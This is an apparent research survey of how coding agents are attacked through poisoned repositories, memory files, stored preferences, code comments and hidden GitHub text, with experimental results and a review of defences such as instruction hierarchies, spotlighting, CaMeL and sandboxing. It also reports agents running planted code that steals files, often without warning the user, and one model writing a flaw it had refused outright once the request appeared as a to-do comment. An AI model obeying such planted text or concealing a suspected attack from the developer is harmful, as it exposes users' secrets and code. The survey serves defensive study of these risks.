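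Setting up an unfamiliar project can be dangerous even if an agent reads the files carefully. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, in which the researchers gained control of a developer's computer after the developer asked Claude Code only to get a newly downloaded project running.

### How the user phrases the request

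To find realistic wordings, Zhu and colleagues collected requests to coding agents from social media and grouped them by style. They then rewrote each task in three of these styles and compared them with a neutral version:

| Wording | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user | Agent completed the task | Completed it with no successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25.8% | 12.7% | 62.3% | 42.5% |
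| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 11.9% | 58.0% | 41.5% |
| Very brief and indirect | 20.5% | 10.6% | 54.7% | 40.5% |
| Vague, with typing errors | 26.5% | 11.9% | 61.4% | 41.8% |

Only the very brief requests differed significantly from the neutral ones (p = 0.036). That is weak evidence after three comparisons, especially since the researchers had picked these styles from a set of 15 because they stood out in a preliminary test on part of the same benchmark.

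The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the lower success rate with brief requests. The first is that the agent explores the project more thoroughly when it has less to go on, and so discovers the planted code. The second is that it does less work and stops before reaching the code. The second fits the data better. In one example, the agent made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands after a brief request, compared with 52 and six after the neutral wording. Warnings were also slightly less common with brief requests, whereas more thorough exploration should have produced more of them.

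The share of runs in which the agent did the job and the attack failed was nearly the same for all four wordings, so users have little to gain from shorter requests.

### Warnings that come too late

One of the three sets of guidance contained ordinary skills, and another contained the same skills plus security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The agent warned the user in 14.8% of runs with the rules, compared with 10.1% without them. The attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, but a rough 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 1.5.

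Zhu and colleagues explain that agents often warned about the attack while it was happening or afterwards. A single command can run an entire test suite, and planted code can send a file in a moment. By the time the agent reads the output and notices a problem, it can report the theft but not reverse it. A rule telling the agent to be careful is of little use unless it makes the agent inspect the files before running them.

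The rules may have helped more during setup, where the agent more often read the relevant file and recognised the problem. Averaged over the four wordings, the attack success rate in that task fell from 26% to 19%, and the warning rate rose from 31% to 43%. For running tests, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 43%, and for the other two tasks it barely changed. Each figure comes from about 160 runs, so even the change during setup could be due to chance.

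More often, the agent gave the user no warning. In the testing task, the attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs and the agent gave a warning in 9.4%, so at least 36% of runs ended with a stolen file and no warning.

### Results for other agents

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment, without added guidance, on three other combinations of agent and model. For the request to run the tests, the results were:

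| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 8.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.9% | 10.6% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 11.5% |

The newer model made little difference in Codex, but the same model was much less vulnerable in OpenCode. This looks like further evidence that the harness matters, but the agents may also have differed in how much work they completed. One table in the paper lists no completed tasks in 610 runs for Claude Code. It also lists a 37% completion rate for Codex with GPT-5.4, while another table lists 64% for the same condition, so the scoring may be wrong. If Claude Code did stop early in many runs, its low attack success rate would be less impressive.

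Running tests remained the riskiest task for all four combinations, but the margin was wide only in Codex. In OpenCode, the attack succeeded almost as often during setup (12.2%) as during test runs.

All of these agents worked without human approval, and the planted code was simple and the same in every project. A developer who reviews each command might stop some of the attacks, but code adapted to a particular project might succeed more often. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) have since automated the poisoning of repositories. They tested it with 384 repositories, four harnesses and 12 models, and report that even commercial agents failed to defend against it.

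## The same aim pursued through written instructions

An attacker who wants an agent to write insecure code can also use written instructions. In the shop's software, the attacker might add a line to the project's guidelines saying that functions needn't check permissions, instead of planting a function that doesn't check them. Researchers tested several kinds of written instruction in 2026, and their results range from no measurable effect to insecure code in more than 90% of programs. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks they gave the models and in what they counted.

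### Between an order and an example

Guidance such as "trust the caller's data" lies between an order and an example. It reads like an instruction, and a reviewer can find it by reading the file. But it doesn't specify a particular action. It shows how code in the project should look, much as three neighbouring functions that don't validate their input would.

It is also often good advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample prompt against over-engineering that tells Claude to trust internal code and validate data only where it enters the system. If the shop's order page rejects negative quantities, the function that calculates the price doesn't need to check for them again. If nothing rejects them, the same advice creates a flaw, and a customer could order minus three lamps and receive a payment. The instruction alone doesn't show which situation applies to the project.

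Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends CLAUDE.md, a project memory file, for coding standards, conventions and "always do X" rules, so an agent that follows a convention planted there is using the file as intended. Claude Code treats the file as "context, not enforced configuration", so the agent may not follow it.

Attackers can also put explicit instructions in the same place. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious dependency that wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to alter the developer's code and conceal the change. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found that instructions already planted in the memory files of Claude Code and Codex could succeed, but that it was hard to make an agent overwrite its own memory files with untrusted content. Neither case shows what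 happens when the planted text is only a convention.

### Memory files that discourage checks

Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested such conventions. For each of 12 CWE classes, they wrote a project memory file that contained no vulnerable code but presented removing defensive checks as good engineering. One version recommended removing the checks, and a longer version insisted on it.

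The researchers chose 36 tasks from SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which an agent fills a gap in a real C or C++ project. They tested three configurations, which were Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each configuration attempted every task without a memory file and with each version of the file. A program counted as secure if it compiled and a known crashing input no longer triggered the flaw.

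The files changed the share of secure programs by −8 to +6 percentage points, a difference of at most three tasks. Four of the six changes were increases, and no agent or version showed a consistent pattern. In every condition, between 80% and 92% of programs passed the developers' own tests.

Results on individual tasks changed more than the small totals show. Six of Qwen's tasks lacked a result in at least one condition, which left 204 pairs of programs, each with one written with a file and one without. In 30 of these pairs, only one program was secure, and these were split evenly between programs written with the file and programs written without it.

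### What one run per task can show

Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, and an agent can give different answers to the same request. If it writes secure code on a task with probability *p*, two runs under identical conditions will disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

For *p* = 0.9, that is 18%. The observed disagreement rate was 15%, so ordinary variation could explain all of it. The file might also have made some tasks less secure and others more secure, perhaps by drawing attention to the missing checks. Only repeated runs of each task could distinguish these explanations.

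With so few tasks, a real effect would also have to be large to stand out. If the file made no difference, the chance that *n* changed results would all go the same way is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

This is 6% for five tasks and 3% for six. At the usual 5% threshold, a configuration with 36 tasks therefore needs a net change of at least six tasks, or 17 percentage points, for a significant result. The 6.3-point effect of a single insecure example in CASE-Bench would be far too small to detect.

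Pooling the configurations gives a somewhat more precise estimate, with a rough 95% interval for the average change of −6.5 to +6.5 points. This interval accounts for each run without a file appearing in two pairs, but the real uncertainty is probably greater because all three agents worked on the same tasks. These files are therefore unlikely to have lowered security by 20 points on average, but they may have lowered it by five.

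The study also lacked a harmless memory file for comparison, so even a clear drop in security might have come from adding several hundred words of guidance, regardless of their content. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to add this control and run each task at least three times.

### What agents said about the file

Claude Code named the memory file in about two thirds of its final messages. On one task, it told the developer that it had left out extra checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. The program was insecure, but a developer who read the message would have known about the flaw and its likely source.

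Qwen and DeepSeek rarely named the file in their final messages but mentioned it much more often in their reasoning. DeepSeek called the insistent version an attack in a third of its sessions, but never the milder one. A more forceful file may be easier for an agent to recognise without being more effective.

Recognising the file as an attack didn't reliably protect the code. In 18 sessions across both models, the reasoning described the file as an attack. Compared with the run without a file, security was worse in three of these sessions and better in two. In one of the 18, DeepSeek decided to disregard the file but still wrote an insecure program. It might have made the same mistake without the file, so this doesn't prove that the file influenced the program. Only four of the 18 sessions ended with a message that mentioned the file, so the developer usually wasn't told about the suspected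 attack.

### Insecure preferences in an assistant's memory

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT also keep memories between sessions, usually about the user. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a case without an attacker. A developer mentions an insecure shortcut while debugging, the assistant stores it as a preference, and that preference influences code in later sessions.

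The researchers used 100 Python tasks and 94 in C, C++, Go and JavaScript. For each task, they stored a preference for the relevant insecure method, then asked for the code in three separate sessions. They compared the results with runs in which memory was off.

The vulnerability rate rose for all four assistants in all five languages, by between 2.7 and 50.3 percentage points:

| Assistant and model | Python, without and with the preference | JavaScript, without and with the preference |
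|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o | 59.5% → 73.3% | 49.3% → 75.4% |
| Gemini, 2.5 Flash | 62.7% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 88.4% |
| Qwen, 3.5-Plus | 61.4% → 64.1% | 59.4% → 91.3% |
| Grok, 4.2 | 64.0% → 68.7% | 51.2% → 91.3% |

Each of these rates averages the chances of getting at least one vulnerable program in one, two and three attempts, so it overstates the chance that a single program is vulnerable. For ChatGPT in Python, the single-program chance rose from 54.3% to 69.0% in one of the paper's tables and from 53.0% to 64.0% in another. The JavaScript results come from only 23 tasks.

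The preferences probably had more effect than the memory files because they were much more specific. Each one named the insecure method the researchers would test for, which made it as relevant to the task as the commented-out code in Huang and colleagues' study. Each also came from the user, whose preferences an assistant is supposed to respect.

Chen and colleagues then gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same words as part of the prompt. In each cell below, the first figure is for ChatGPT and the second for Gemini, on the Python tasks:

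| Where the model read the preference | Increase in vulnerable programs, in percentage points | Vulnerable programs with a warning | Answers that mentioned the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | 11.0 and 15.3 | 27.6% and 15.2% | 2.3% and 10.3% |
| User's prompt | 8.3 and 7.0 | 67.4% and 57.5% | 56.3% and 57.3% |
| System prompt | 7.4 and 8.0 | 39.9% and 42.2% | 15.3% and 28.7% |

Moving the preference from the user's prompt into memory changed what the assistants told the user far more than it changed their code. ChatGPT wrote only about eight more vulnerable programs out of 300 when the preference was in memory, a difference that could easily be chance. But it mentioned the preference in 2.3% of its answers, compared with 56.3% when the preference was in the prompt.

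With stored preferences, the share of vulnerable programs that came with a warning rose slightly, from 22.0% to 27.6% for ChatGPT and from 13.9% to 15.2% for Gemini. Chen and colleagues conclude that stored preferences weaken the assistants' tendency to warn, because this warning rate rose less than the vulnerability rate. That doesn't follow, because the warning rate is a share of the vulnerable programs, so warnings would keep pace even if it stayed level. The practical problem is that more of the programs were vulnerable, so the share of all programs that were vulnerable and came without a warning rose by about 5 points for ChatGPT and 12 for Gemini.

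A stored preference can also be hard to correct. When the user stated the opposite preference, ChatGPT replaced the old entry, but Gemini kept both. Gemini's code still became about as secure as it had been without the memory. Adding 14 harmless preferences to ChatGPT's memory didn't weaken the effect of the insecure one.

A preference states the insecure choice openly, so software can check for that choice before storing the preference. In a test, a language model flagged all 29 risky entries for ChatGPT and all 28 for Gemini. The researchers didn't test harmless entries, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

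### Instructions in code comments

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested insecure instructions placed in the code itself. They gave ten open models 700 unfinished Python web applications, each with a comment that described what the missing code should do in an insecure way. For comparison, the models also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks. A set of five automatic detectors then looked for flaws of at least medium severity:

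| Model | Flawed programs, ordinary tasks | Flawed programs, insecure comments |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 7B | 3.6% | 77.4% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 2.9% | 77.6% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro 3B | 1.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct 7B | 3.6% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder Instruct 6.7B | 3.0% | 85.0% |
| Granite Code Instruct 3B | 3.7% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder Base 6.7B | 4.7% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Base 7B | 4.6% | 88.4% |
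| StarCoder2 Instruct 3B | 5.1% | 88.6% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro Base 3B | 4.4% | 92.3% |

Rates were similar for models trained to follow instructions, which averaged 84.5%, and models without that training, which averaged 86.5%. Model size made no clear difference, though the range of sizes was narrow. Without the detector that matched known patterns, the rates with insecure comments fell to roughly 46–79%, still far above those for ordinary tasks.

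The prompt told the models to complete the parts of the code marked by the comments, so the comments were the task, and a model that carried them out was following the user's instructions as well as the attacker's. The gap between the two columns therefore doesn't measure the effect of a hidden instruction. In the paper's example, the requested feature is dangerous by design, which leaves little room for a secure version.

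The comparison tasks were also much safer to begin with. Every application with an insecure comment passed user input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks left little room for flaws. In scenarios where mistakes were likely, Pearce and colleagues found flaws in roughly 40% of Copilot's suggestions even without an attacker. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that a better baseline would use the same 700 applications with neutral comments.

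They also tested how well automatic screening caught the flawed programs afterwards. Bandit, a static analysis tool for Python, caught 21.4% of them, and a tool that traces untrusted input through the code caught 32.1%. A small language model used as a judge caught 71.0%. All three together caught 78.4%.

Even that may be too optimistic, because the three screens were among the detectors used to decide which programs were flawed, so a flaw that every detector missed wouldn't count against them. When the researchers excluded the screens under test from that decision, the share missed by all three rose from 21.6% to 25.5%.

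None of the ten models has more than 13 billion parameters, and none worked as an agent. Munir and colleagues give one example from a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It refused a direct request to write a particular flaw, then wrote it when the same aim appeared as a to-do comment in unfinished code. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests the problem isn't limited to small models.

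### Real hidden instructions on GitHub

All of those instructions came from researchers. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for real-world ones by searching 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display to human readers but that an agent receives in full.

Researchers found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI, of which only 43 were attacks. Projects used two thirds of the texts to coordinate their own agents. Most of the rest restricted what contributors' agents could do or set the language and tone of AI reviews.

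The wording of an instruction, even a direct command, did not reliably show its intent. Just before the manual review, a language model used in the search labelled 1,019 items as attacks, of which the reviewers confirmed only 32. The reviewers defined an attack by whom it harmed. By that definition, it is an attack when an outsider tells a project's agent to skip a security check, but only configuration when the project tells its own agent to skip an issue.

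The researchers then replayed the 43 attacks offline. For each attack, five models each played the kind of agent it had targeted, using simulated tools that recorded requests without carrying them out. A response counted as compliance only if the model took the attacker's action with the hidden text present but not with it removed.

| Model | Followed the attack, out of 43 | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
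|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed 8 attacks (19%), one of them only in part. The other four followed none, but Opus gave no answer in half of the runs, so it didn't complete the legitimate task in those runs either. In six cases, it also gave no answer when the hidden text was absent.

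Each model gave one response per attack, so an attack that needed several steps could complete only its first step. With 43 attempts, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Eleven of the attacks were copies of the same bait issue, so the sample is less varied than it looks. Nakibly and Babo treat the experiment as evidence that the attacks could work, not as an estimate of how often they do.

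Hardly any attackers wanted insecure code. Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 tried to use the agent for a side job, and 8 tried to forge its verdict on an issue or a change. One side job was a request for a new feature with a backdoor. Luna complied with half of the attempts to forge a verdict, 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, and none of the side jobs.

### Why the results don't form a ranking

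These results are weak evidence that comments are the most dangerous channel and hidden commands the least. Almost no developer would want a model to send a token to a stranger, so its refusal to do so is little evidence of whether it would leave out a bounds check, an omission that can look like a normal choice in a working program. The same applies to the plain commands in the skill study by Qu and colleagues, none of which Claude Code carried out.

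The memory-file study is the closest match to the repository experiments by Sun and colleagues. In both, agents filled in missing code in C and C++ projects, and the researchers tested the result with an input known to cause a crash. Sun and colleagues found differences of 25 to 49 percentage points between secure and insecure surrounding code, while the memory files had no clear effect.

That might mean that agents copy code more readily than they follow advice about it. But every project in the repository experiments contained a close template for the task, whereas the memory files gave general advice, and their tasks were chosen without regard to whether the project had similar code. Some of the existing code may also have included checks, and the agents might have followed it instead of the memory file.

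Researchers could test this by adding the memory files to both versions of the projects that Sun and colleagues prepared. If agents left out the checks mainly when the surrounding code was insecure, the code would matter more than the written guidance. If the files lowered security in both versions, a team would need to guard its conventions as carefully as its code.

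## Whether defences against injected instructions catch planted examples

Developers protect agents from injected instructions by training the model to ignore commands in the text it reads, marking or filtering the text, or limiting which actions that text can trigger. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that current defences are built on the assumption that an attack arrives as an instruction. A planted example contains no instruction, so we should expect most of these defences to miss it. This is largely true when an agent copies a flaw into its code, but less so when the planted code makes the agent do something harmful immediately.

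### Ranking the sources of instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The current order is system, developer, user and then tool output, which includes any file an agent opens. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Start with the set *B*₀ of all possible responses. Then go through the roles from highest to lowest, and let *Cᵢ* be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role *i*:

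$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if at least one response is in both sets}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A lower role's instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher one.

Suppose the shop's developer asks for dates with the year first, and a comment in a file tells the agent to put the month first. The agent can't do both, so it should ignore the comment. Now suppose the developer asks for a function to record cancellations without mentioning permissions, and the neighbouring functions never check them. Those functions contain no instructions for the rule to rank. Even if the agent treated the missing checks as a kind of instruction, following it wouldn't conflict with the request, so the rule would allow it.

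If the developer asks for secure code, an insecure example conflicts with that request, and the rule favours the developer. But the model still has to notice that the pattern it is about to copy violates the request. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, security reminders reduced the effect of insecure code but did not remove it.

Training has made the instruction hierarchy much more reliable. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts such as a system message that forbids revealing a PIN and a later message that tries to extract it. Its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. People paid to break the rule succeeded on 11.7% of their tasks, down from 36.2%, although they made more attempts. Open models may be less reliable. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark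 on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when the instructions agreed. These results all concern conflicts between instructions, so they are weak evidence about whether models will imitate planted examples.

### Separating commands from data

StruQ, another training method, gives untrusted text its own type of message and trains the model to take commands only from the other types. SecAlign builds on this by showing the model two answers to the same prompt and training it to prefer the safe one. In an example from *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), the user asks for a recipe for a named dish. The untrusted data consist of the word "Omelette" and a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga.

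The preferred answer has to use the data, because a model that ignored the word "Omelette" couldn't do the task. The training therefore teaches a model to disregard commands in the data but keep relying on everything else there. For a coding agent, the neighbouring functions are data just as "Omelette" is, so one that copies a flaw from them is doing what this training rewards.

The current version works well against commands. It lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B from 53.8% to 0.5% on one agent benchmark and from 14.7% to 1.9% on another. Chen and colleagues also found that when the injected command always came at the end of the data in training, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. It then completed only 15.5% of the ordinary tasks on one benchmark, compared with 84.5% when the command's position varied.

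Training models to distrust examples could cause a similar problem. A model might learn to ignore nearby code altogether, and developers would lose the consistency they wanted. Among the studies above, only Štorek and colleagues tried training against renamed code. They had little success, though they used only small classifiers.

### Marking text and detecting attacks

Some defences change the input text and leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting (2024) marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. It lowered attack success from over 50% to below 2% in its original tests, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*.

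The mark depends on where the text came from, so it would cover a planted example too. But if an agent's harness marked everything the agent read from the project, secure and insecure functions would carry the same mark. The mark would remind the model not to obey the text, but the user would still want new code to match the existing code.

DataSentinel is a detector that gives a model a test instruction together with the suspect text. If the model fails to carry out the instruction, the text probably contains a competing command. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* notes that this method can't flag text that makes a false claim but gives no order. It probably can't flag an insecure function either, since that gives no order.

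Other defences learn from labelled attacks but may learn little more than how attacks are usually worded. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding a single token common in attack data increased refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%. A planted function that works but lacks a permission check is unlikely to resemble the attacks in such a dataset.

Better training data would not fully solve this problem. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that catching a well-developed attack is as hard as detecting a lie, and that the necessary context is often missing. Judging whether a function is insecure can be just as hard. A detector that sees only the shop's price calculation can't determine whether the order page has already rejected negative quantities.

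### Restricting what untrusted data can trigger

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is designed to limit the consequences when an attack fools the model. It uses two models. One writes a program to carry out the user's request, and the other reads untrusted text but can't use tools. Software tags each piece of data with its origin and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, compares the tags with a security policy whenever the program calls a tool. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a program takes a sender's address from an email and writes a reply. The address stays tagged as untrusted, so a policy can take that into account before the reply is sent.

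CaMeL relies on the origin of data and not its wording, so it can track a planted example. If the file counts as untrusted, code that a model bases on it should be untrusted too. But an agent's job is to write new code based on existing code, so almost everything it produced would be marked untrusted. Blocking all of that code would stop the agent from working, and allowing it would let the flaw through. The policy can't pick out the flawed code, because it is based on the tool, its inputs and their origin, none of which shows whether a function lacks a check.

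A team could treat its own reviewed code as trusted and everything downloaded as untrusted. That might keep examples from outside packages away from sensitive parts of the project, but it would not protect against a flaw that a contributor planted in the reviewed code or left there by accident.

CaMeL also has gaps in the protection it is meant to provide. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), untrusted data can still influence which branch of a plan the agent follows, and the software can leave a "trusted" tag on a value that depends indirectly on untrusted data.

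### Did the user ask for the flaw?

One possible reason these defences miss planted examples is that the agent is doing what the user asked. The user wants code that fits the project, so a defence that protects the user's intentions would not be triggered.

This explains the date format well but security flaws only partly. A developer who asks for a function in the project's style hasn't asked the agent to leave out permission checks as the existing code does, and would usually object if they noticed. But the request does make the flaw hard to separate from the conventions the developer wants. A defence could try to separate them by judging the code itself, but none of the defences above was designed to do so.

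The explanation doesn't work for immediate harm. A developer who asks for a sales report hasn't asked the agent to send passwords to a stranger. A policy that blocks the transfer works whether the agent is following a command or copying sample code from a skill.

### Tests on attacks without instructions

A search found no tests of these defences against planted insecure code, so the claim that they miss it rests mainly on reasoning. The closest evidence comes from question answering. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on questions that a model had to answer from retrieved passages. In one experiment, the attacker misled the model by adding false information that didn't need to contain an instruction. As with planted code, the user wanted the model to use the passages.

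The paper also reports results for injected commands on the same set of questions, which allows a direct comparison. The fixed attack combined several known tricks, while the adaptive attack rewrote its command in response to the defence:

| Defence | Fixed commands succeeded | Adaptive commands succeeded | False information succeeded | Useful answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 100% | 81% | 91% |
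| PISanitizer | 5% | 92% | 67% | 91% |
| SecAlign++ | 5% | 8% | 58% | 78% |
| DataFilter | 33% | 82% | 78% | 83% |
| PromptArmor | 62% | 98% | 82% | 91% |
| DataSentinel | 23% | 37% | 44% | 80% |
| PromptGuard | 21% | 99% | 74% | 83% |
| AttentionTracker | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 23% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, provides the clearest evidence. It resisted commands well even when the attacker adapted to it, but false information succeeded 58% of the time, so general weakness doesn't explain that failure. Five of the other defences were at least as vulnerable to adaptive commands as to false information, so their weakness isn't specific to attacks without instructions.

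AttentionTracker stopped nearly every attack, but it did so by blocking nearly every passage, including harmless ones. DataSentinel worked better against false information than its design suggests, cutting the attack success rate from 81% to 44%. Some of that drop may come from false alarms, because DataSentinel also lowered the share of useful answers from 91% to 80% when there was no attack.

These experiments used a small model, Qwen3-4B, by default. Planted flaws in code could be easier to catch than false facts, because a missing bounds check may be visible in the code, while a model can often check a false statement only against outside knowledge. A defence would have to examine the code for flaws to benefit from this.

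### A filter that measures influence

*CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing planted examples, with a filter made for code. The filter examines comments, text strings, names and pieces of code that are barely connected to the rest of the program. Its first two stages look for suspicious wording and statistically unusual text. The third replaces an item with something neutral and measures how much a small local model's predictions change. A large change suggests that the item is steering the output, even if it looks innocent.

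This third stage doesn't depend on an instruction, so it can detect instruction-free attacks like XOXO. On XOXO's renamed code, the filter had an F1 score of 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.22 to 0.72 for three other defences made for code. Across the attacks in the study, the filter also lowered the success rate on three commercial models from 18–27% to 6–8%.

However, influential examples aren't always harmful. The three date functions strongly influence the fourth, and developers want them to. The names of safeguards can also be a useful influence. When Yu and colleagues gave the relevant safeguard a neutral name throughout the project, the secure pass rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. A filter that neutralises influential names could therefore make some code less secure.

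CodeSentinel also wasn't designed to judge an ordinary working function that lacks a check. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully handle influences spread over many files or long sessions with an agent. Using it to clean harmless code lowered the pass rate on one set of short programming problems by 6.2 points.

### What permissions and isolation can limit

A more traditional defence is to limit the damage an agent can do, so that what it reads matters less. OpenAI reasons that an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). If the developer can't make the source safe, they can guard the sink. For example, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate mechanism can ask the user to confirm or block the transfer.

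Running the agent without access to passwords or the network is probably the best protection against planted code that it runs. A malicious test file can't steal passwords that aren't there, or send files anywhere without a network connection. This protection doesn't depend on the agent recognising the danger or even reading the file, which it sometimes didn't do in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

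An agent can write an insecure function without taking a forbidden action. It must be able to edit source files, and it uses the same permission whether it includes a security check or leaves it out.

In the CASE-Bench experiments, the agents worked in an isolated environment without network access and could edit only one gap in the project. Even so, 53–56% of their programs were correct but exploitable.

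Permissions can help indirectly if they stop an agent from adding code to the main project without approval. The security of the code then depends on how good the review is.

### Static analysis and exploit tests

Defences that examine the finished code have one clear advantage, which is that they don't need to know why the flaw is there. The same test can catch a copied flaw, a planted one or an ordinary mistake. How often they do so is another matter. These are the full counts behind Yu and colleagues' comparison of static analysis with exploits:

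| | Exploit failed | Exploit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No warning from static analysis | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Warning from static analysis | 1,901 | 13,167 |

Static analysis missed 40% of the exploitable programs, including some whose bounds checks were off by one. Of the 13,916 programs without a warning, 63% were exploitable. This was only modestly lower than the 76% for all the programs, so the absence of a warning was weak evidence that a program was safe.

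The warnings look better, since the exploit confirmed 87% of them. But this is largely because so many of the programs were flawed. Suppose that only 5% of the changes to an ordinary project had a flaw, and that static analysis kept the same rates of detection and false alarms. The share of warnings that were right would be

$$\frac{0.05\times0.60}{0.05\times0.60+0.95\times0.27}\approx 10\%$$

Developers may stop reading warnings if they find nothing wrong nine times out of ten. The share of warnings that point to real flaws could be higher than one in ten, though, because an exploit can miss a flaw.

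Teams could also scan existing code before an agent uses it as a template. Yu and colleagues recommend this because a warning is reason enough to choose another example, even if nobody has proved the code insecure. The scans in their study did better on existing code than on the models' output, catching 83% of the original flawed versions and flagging 13% of the repaired ones. But those scans looked specifically for the type of flaw in each task, and a team usually doesn't know what to look for. The recommendation remains untested, and CodeBreaker has shown that attackers can write flawed code that scanners miss.

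Openly harmful actions in skills seem easier to catch, as the static analysis by Qu and colleagues showed. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combined fixed patterns with a language model. It caught 77% of malicious skill files and wrongly flagged 1.13% of harmless ones.

Exploit tests give stronger evidence than scans, but somebody has to think of the attack first, and new code has no published exploit to work from. CASE-Bench relied on flaws that people had already found and documented. Even then, it kept only 144 of its initial 1,236 records, and rebuilding an old version of a project took several hours of work.

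A team can still write tests for rules it already knows, though a test covers only the attacks its author had in mind. In OpenEMR, a test could log in as a user without the right permission, try to amend a patient's record and confirm that the attempt fails. It would have caught the missing permission check in any of the agents' programs, whichever page they had copied.

### Tracking where the context came from

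Provenance tracking would record the source of each piece of text that a model read before it wrote a program. Version control can already show who last changed a line of code, but it doesn't record which lines were in an agent's context when the agent made a mistake.

With such a record, a team that found a flaw could look through the agent's context for similar code, see who wrote it and search for other programs written from the same example. This should work better for a planted example than for a renamed variable, because the example contains a visible flaw. The record alone wouldn't prove that the agent had copied the example, so the team would still need to rerun the task without it.

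Štorek and colleagues consider provenance tracking promising but haven't tested it. They expect it to need too much storage and computation to be practical unless someone can adapt more efficient methods from intrusion detection. Investigators might also find that the company behind a commercial model has withdrawn the version that wrote the code.

Štorek and colleagues also discuss processing text from different sources separately, so that a team could see how much each source affected the output. They think this will require a much better understanding of how language models work internally. Neither method would show whether code from a trusted colleague is secure.

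### Retrieving the project's safeguards

Software can try to put good examples into the context instead of keeping bad ones out. Most search tools look for code that resembles the task, but that code may well be a similar function with the same flaw. Yu and colleagues tested a method that finds code by following the flow of data.

The software first finds the untrusted values that reach the unfinished code, and the sensitive operations, such as a database write, that its result can reach. It then looks for the paths between them and for any conditions along the way that decide whether the program may proceed. Finally, it gives the model these paths and conditions, starting with the shortest path. Each row below averages six models over all 145 tasks:

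| What the model saw | Working code | Secure pass rate | Correct but exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unfinished file only | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| The file and security code from another project | 56.2% | 12.9% | 43.3% |
| The file and a security reminder | 55.1% | 13.9% | 41.2% |
| The file and code that Claude Code selected | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% |
| The file and context from CodeGuarder | 58.8% | 16.8% | 42.0% |
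| The file and code found by data flow | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| The file and expert-chosen code | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% |

Following the data raised the secure pass rate from 12.6% with the unfinished file alone to 18.1%, a 5.5-percentage-point gain that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). The method also beat a simple security reminder by 4.2 points, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more, so the method may still be better than a reminder.

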